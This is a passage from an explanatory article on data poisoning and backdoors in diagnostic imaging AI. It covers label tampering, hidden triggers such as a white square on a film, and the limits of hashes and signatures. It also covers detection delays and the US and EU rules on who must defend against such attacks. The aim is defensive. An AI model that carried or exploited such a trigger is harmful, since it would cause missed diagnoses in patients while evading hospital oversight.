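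Access logs record who opened or changed each file and when. A label record should identify the person or program that assigned the diagnosis and the evidence they used, and should keep earlier labels instead of overwriting them. If one account changed 80 pneumonia labels to "no pneumonia" in one night, an investigator could use these records to find all 80 in minutes, and the developer could retrain the model without them. A radiologist would need days to find the same labels by searching 8,000 films.

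Digital signatures and hashes can prove where data came from and whether it has changed since, but not that the data is correct. If a technician tapes a small metal marker to the detector, the scanner will still sign the marked images. A dishonest radiologist can sign a false diagnosis with a valid key. If a hospital starts hashing its archive after an attack, the poisoned files will pass every later check as unchanged.

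Abtahi and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which 200 to 500 paid recruits visit real clinics over 12 to 18 months and report scripted symptoms. AI scribes write the visits into the records, which later become training data. The scenario concerns written records rather than images, but it illustrates the limit of checking data's origin and history, because every record would pass both checks even though its content was false.

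A hospital that buys a model can check the file's hash to confirm that it is running the version it tested, but this check won't detect a backdoor that was already in the supplier's copy.

### Is six to twelve months realistic?

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detecting poisoning in health care commonly takes 6 to 12 months. They give different ranges elsewhere in the paper: 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass standard validation, more than a year for federated training, and "often 12–24+ months" in the conclusion. All of these figures are expert judgements informed by laboratory studies.

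The control chart roughly suggests that a department that learned every diagnosis and charted the right group would need about six months to detect a 20-point drop in sensitivity. The lower end of the estimate is therefore plausible for a hospital that monitors well. A hospital that doesn't follow outcomes by group has no obvious reason to notice the drop in 12 months or in five years. A trigger on one film in 1,000 would stay hidden even at a hospital that follows them. The estimate therefore seems optimistic for most hospitals, assuming that few chart missed diagnoses by group.

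Pooling data across departments would help more than anything else. Ten similar departments using the same poisoned model together see 200,000 patients a year, so they would reach the audit's 4,800 patients in nine days. Abtahi and colleagues argue that the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) hinder the comparisons across patients and hospitals that would reveal an attack. They call it a paradox that laws protecting patients also help attackers go undetected.

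They base this on their reading of the two laws, which they say isn't legal advice. But they read both laws as allowing data processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and they describe the difficulties as "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". In practice, most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

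Privacy is much less of an obstacle to an audit by subgroup. Each hospital can count its own pneumonia cases and misses and send the others two numbers per group, such as "25 cases, 8 missed", without sharing any films. Very small groups need some care, since a count of one may identify a patient. The privacy argument is stronger when investigators later want to see the suspicious films or trace one person's edits across several hospitals. In federated training, the system's design is the obstacle, so changing the law wouldn't remove it.

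Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this year's amendments to the AI Act extend the legal basis under the GDPR for certain data processing to detect bias. This might cover an auditor's test for lower sensitivity in women or young patients, but probably not a search for a hidden trigger.

The European Health Data Space is a planned network linking health data across the 27 EU member states. Abtahi and colleagues expect its privacy protections to make attacks harder to trace and possibly delay detection by 12 to 24 months. But they also suggest that comparing results between countries could reveal poisoning, because the countries differ in their patients and medical practice.

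### What US law requires

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft and is not binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that began this month.

The binding rules are more general, and none requires manufacturers to test specifically for a backdoor. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices with software that can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must plan how to find and fix security weaknesses after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the software components. Other federal rules require a quality system and reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

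The FDA expects security testing of AI devices to include at least fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed files, and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. Neither is designed to find a backdoor in the model, since a film with a trigger, such as a white square in the corner, is a well-formed file that can be submitted without breaking in. For devices that enter the market through the 510(k) route, by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, the FDA generally doesn't require a plan to monitor performance after sale.

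Non-binding advice can still have force when the FDA asks about it. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. The law firm says the FDA asks these questions even about products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port.

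### What EU law will require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks, which manipulate the training data or the pretrained components of a model. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for dispute over when measures are required, and the article prescribes no particular test. Abtahi and colleagues criticize both the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation for not specifically requiring adversarial testing of AI-enabled devices.

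It also doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, to AI in products covered by the EU's safety legislation, including medical devices. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education have an earlier deadline of 2 December 2027. A classifier already on sale before its deadline comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly.

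Manufacturers of diagnostic AI must comply with both the AI Act and the device regulations, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026). That may change before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal to make the device regulations the primary framework. Those regulations already require manufacturers to build in information security and report serious incidents, but they do not specifically address data poisoning.

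NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which defines many of the terms used for these attacks, creates no duties in either place. A hospital buying a classifier could still ask the supplier which of the attacks listed in the taxonomy it has tested for.

### Who has to do what

| | United States, now | European Union, from 2 August 2028 | Worth doing anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Run a quality system, manage security weaknesses in connected devices, report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Take appropriate measures against data poisoning, govern training data, keep logs, monitor the device after sale | Keep hashes and label histories, test on trusted films by subgroup, try plausible triggers |
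| Hospitals | Report deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer | Follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it and tell the provider if it may be dangerous | Keep a private trusted test set, repeat the test after updates, chart misses by group, keep the previous version |
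| Clinicians | No separate federal duty to report, though they can do so voluntarily | Carry out the oversight that the hospital assigns to them | Report obvious misses, label trusted films, follow up a sample of cleared patients |

Neither system requires clinicians to recognise poisoning. Both give clinicians a role in oversight and reporting, and leave the technical defences to manufacturers, who have the training data. Abtahi and colleagues would also require recurring security training, so that clinicians learn to report errors that cluster in one group of patients.

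The right to run its own tests may matter more to a hospital than regular checks on training data and anti-poisoning measures. A purchase contract can require the supplier to announce every update in advance, let the hospital test it first and keep the old version available. It can also require the supplier to disclose the source of any pretrained network and to preserve the training files. Karolinska Institutet quotes Abtahi as saying that the AI Act "helps, but it won't solve everything on its own", partly because the harm may become visible only months or years later. If the supplier had deleted its training files by then, investigators could not examine them.
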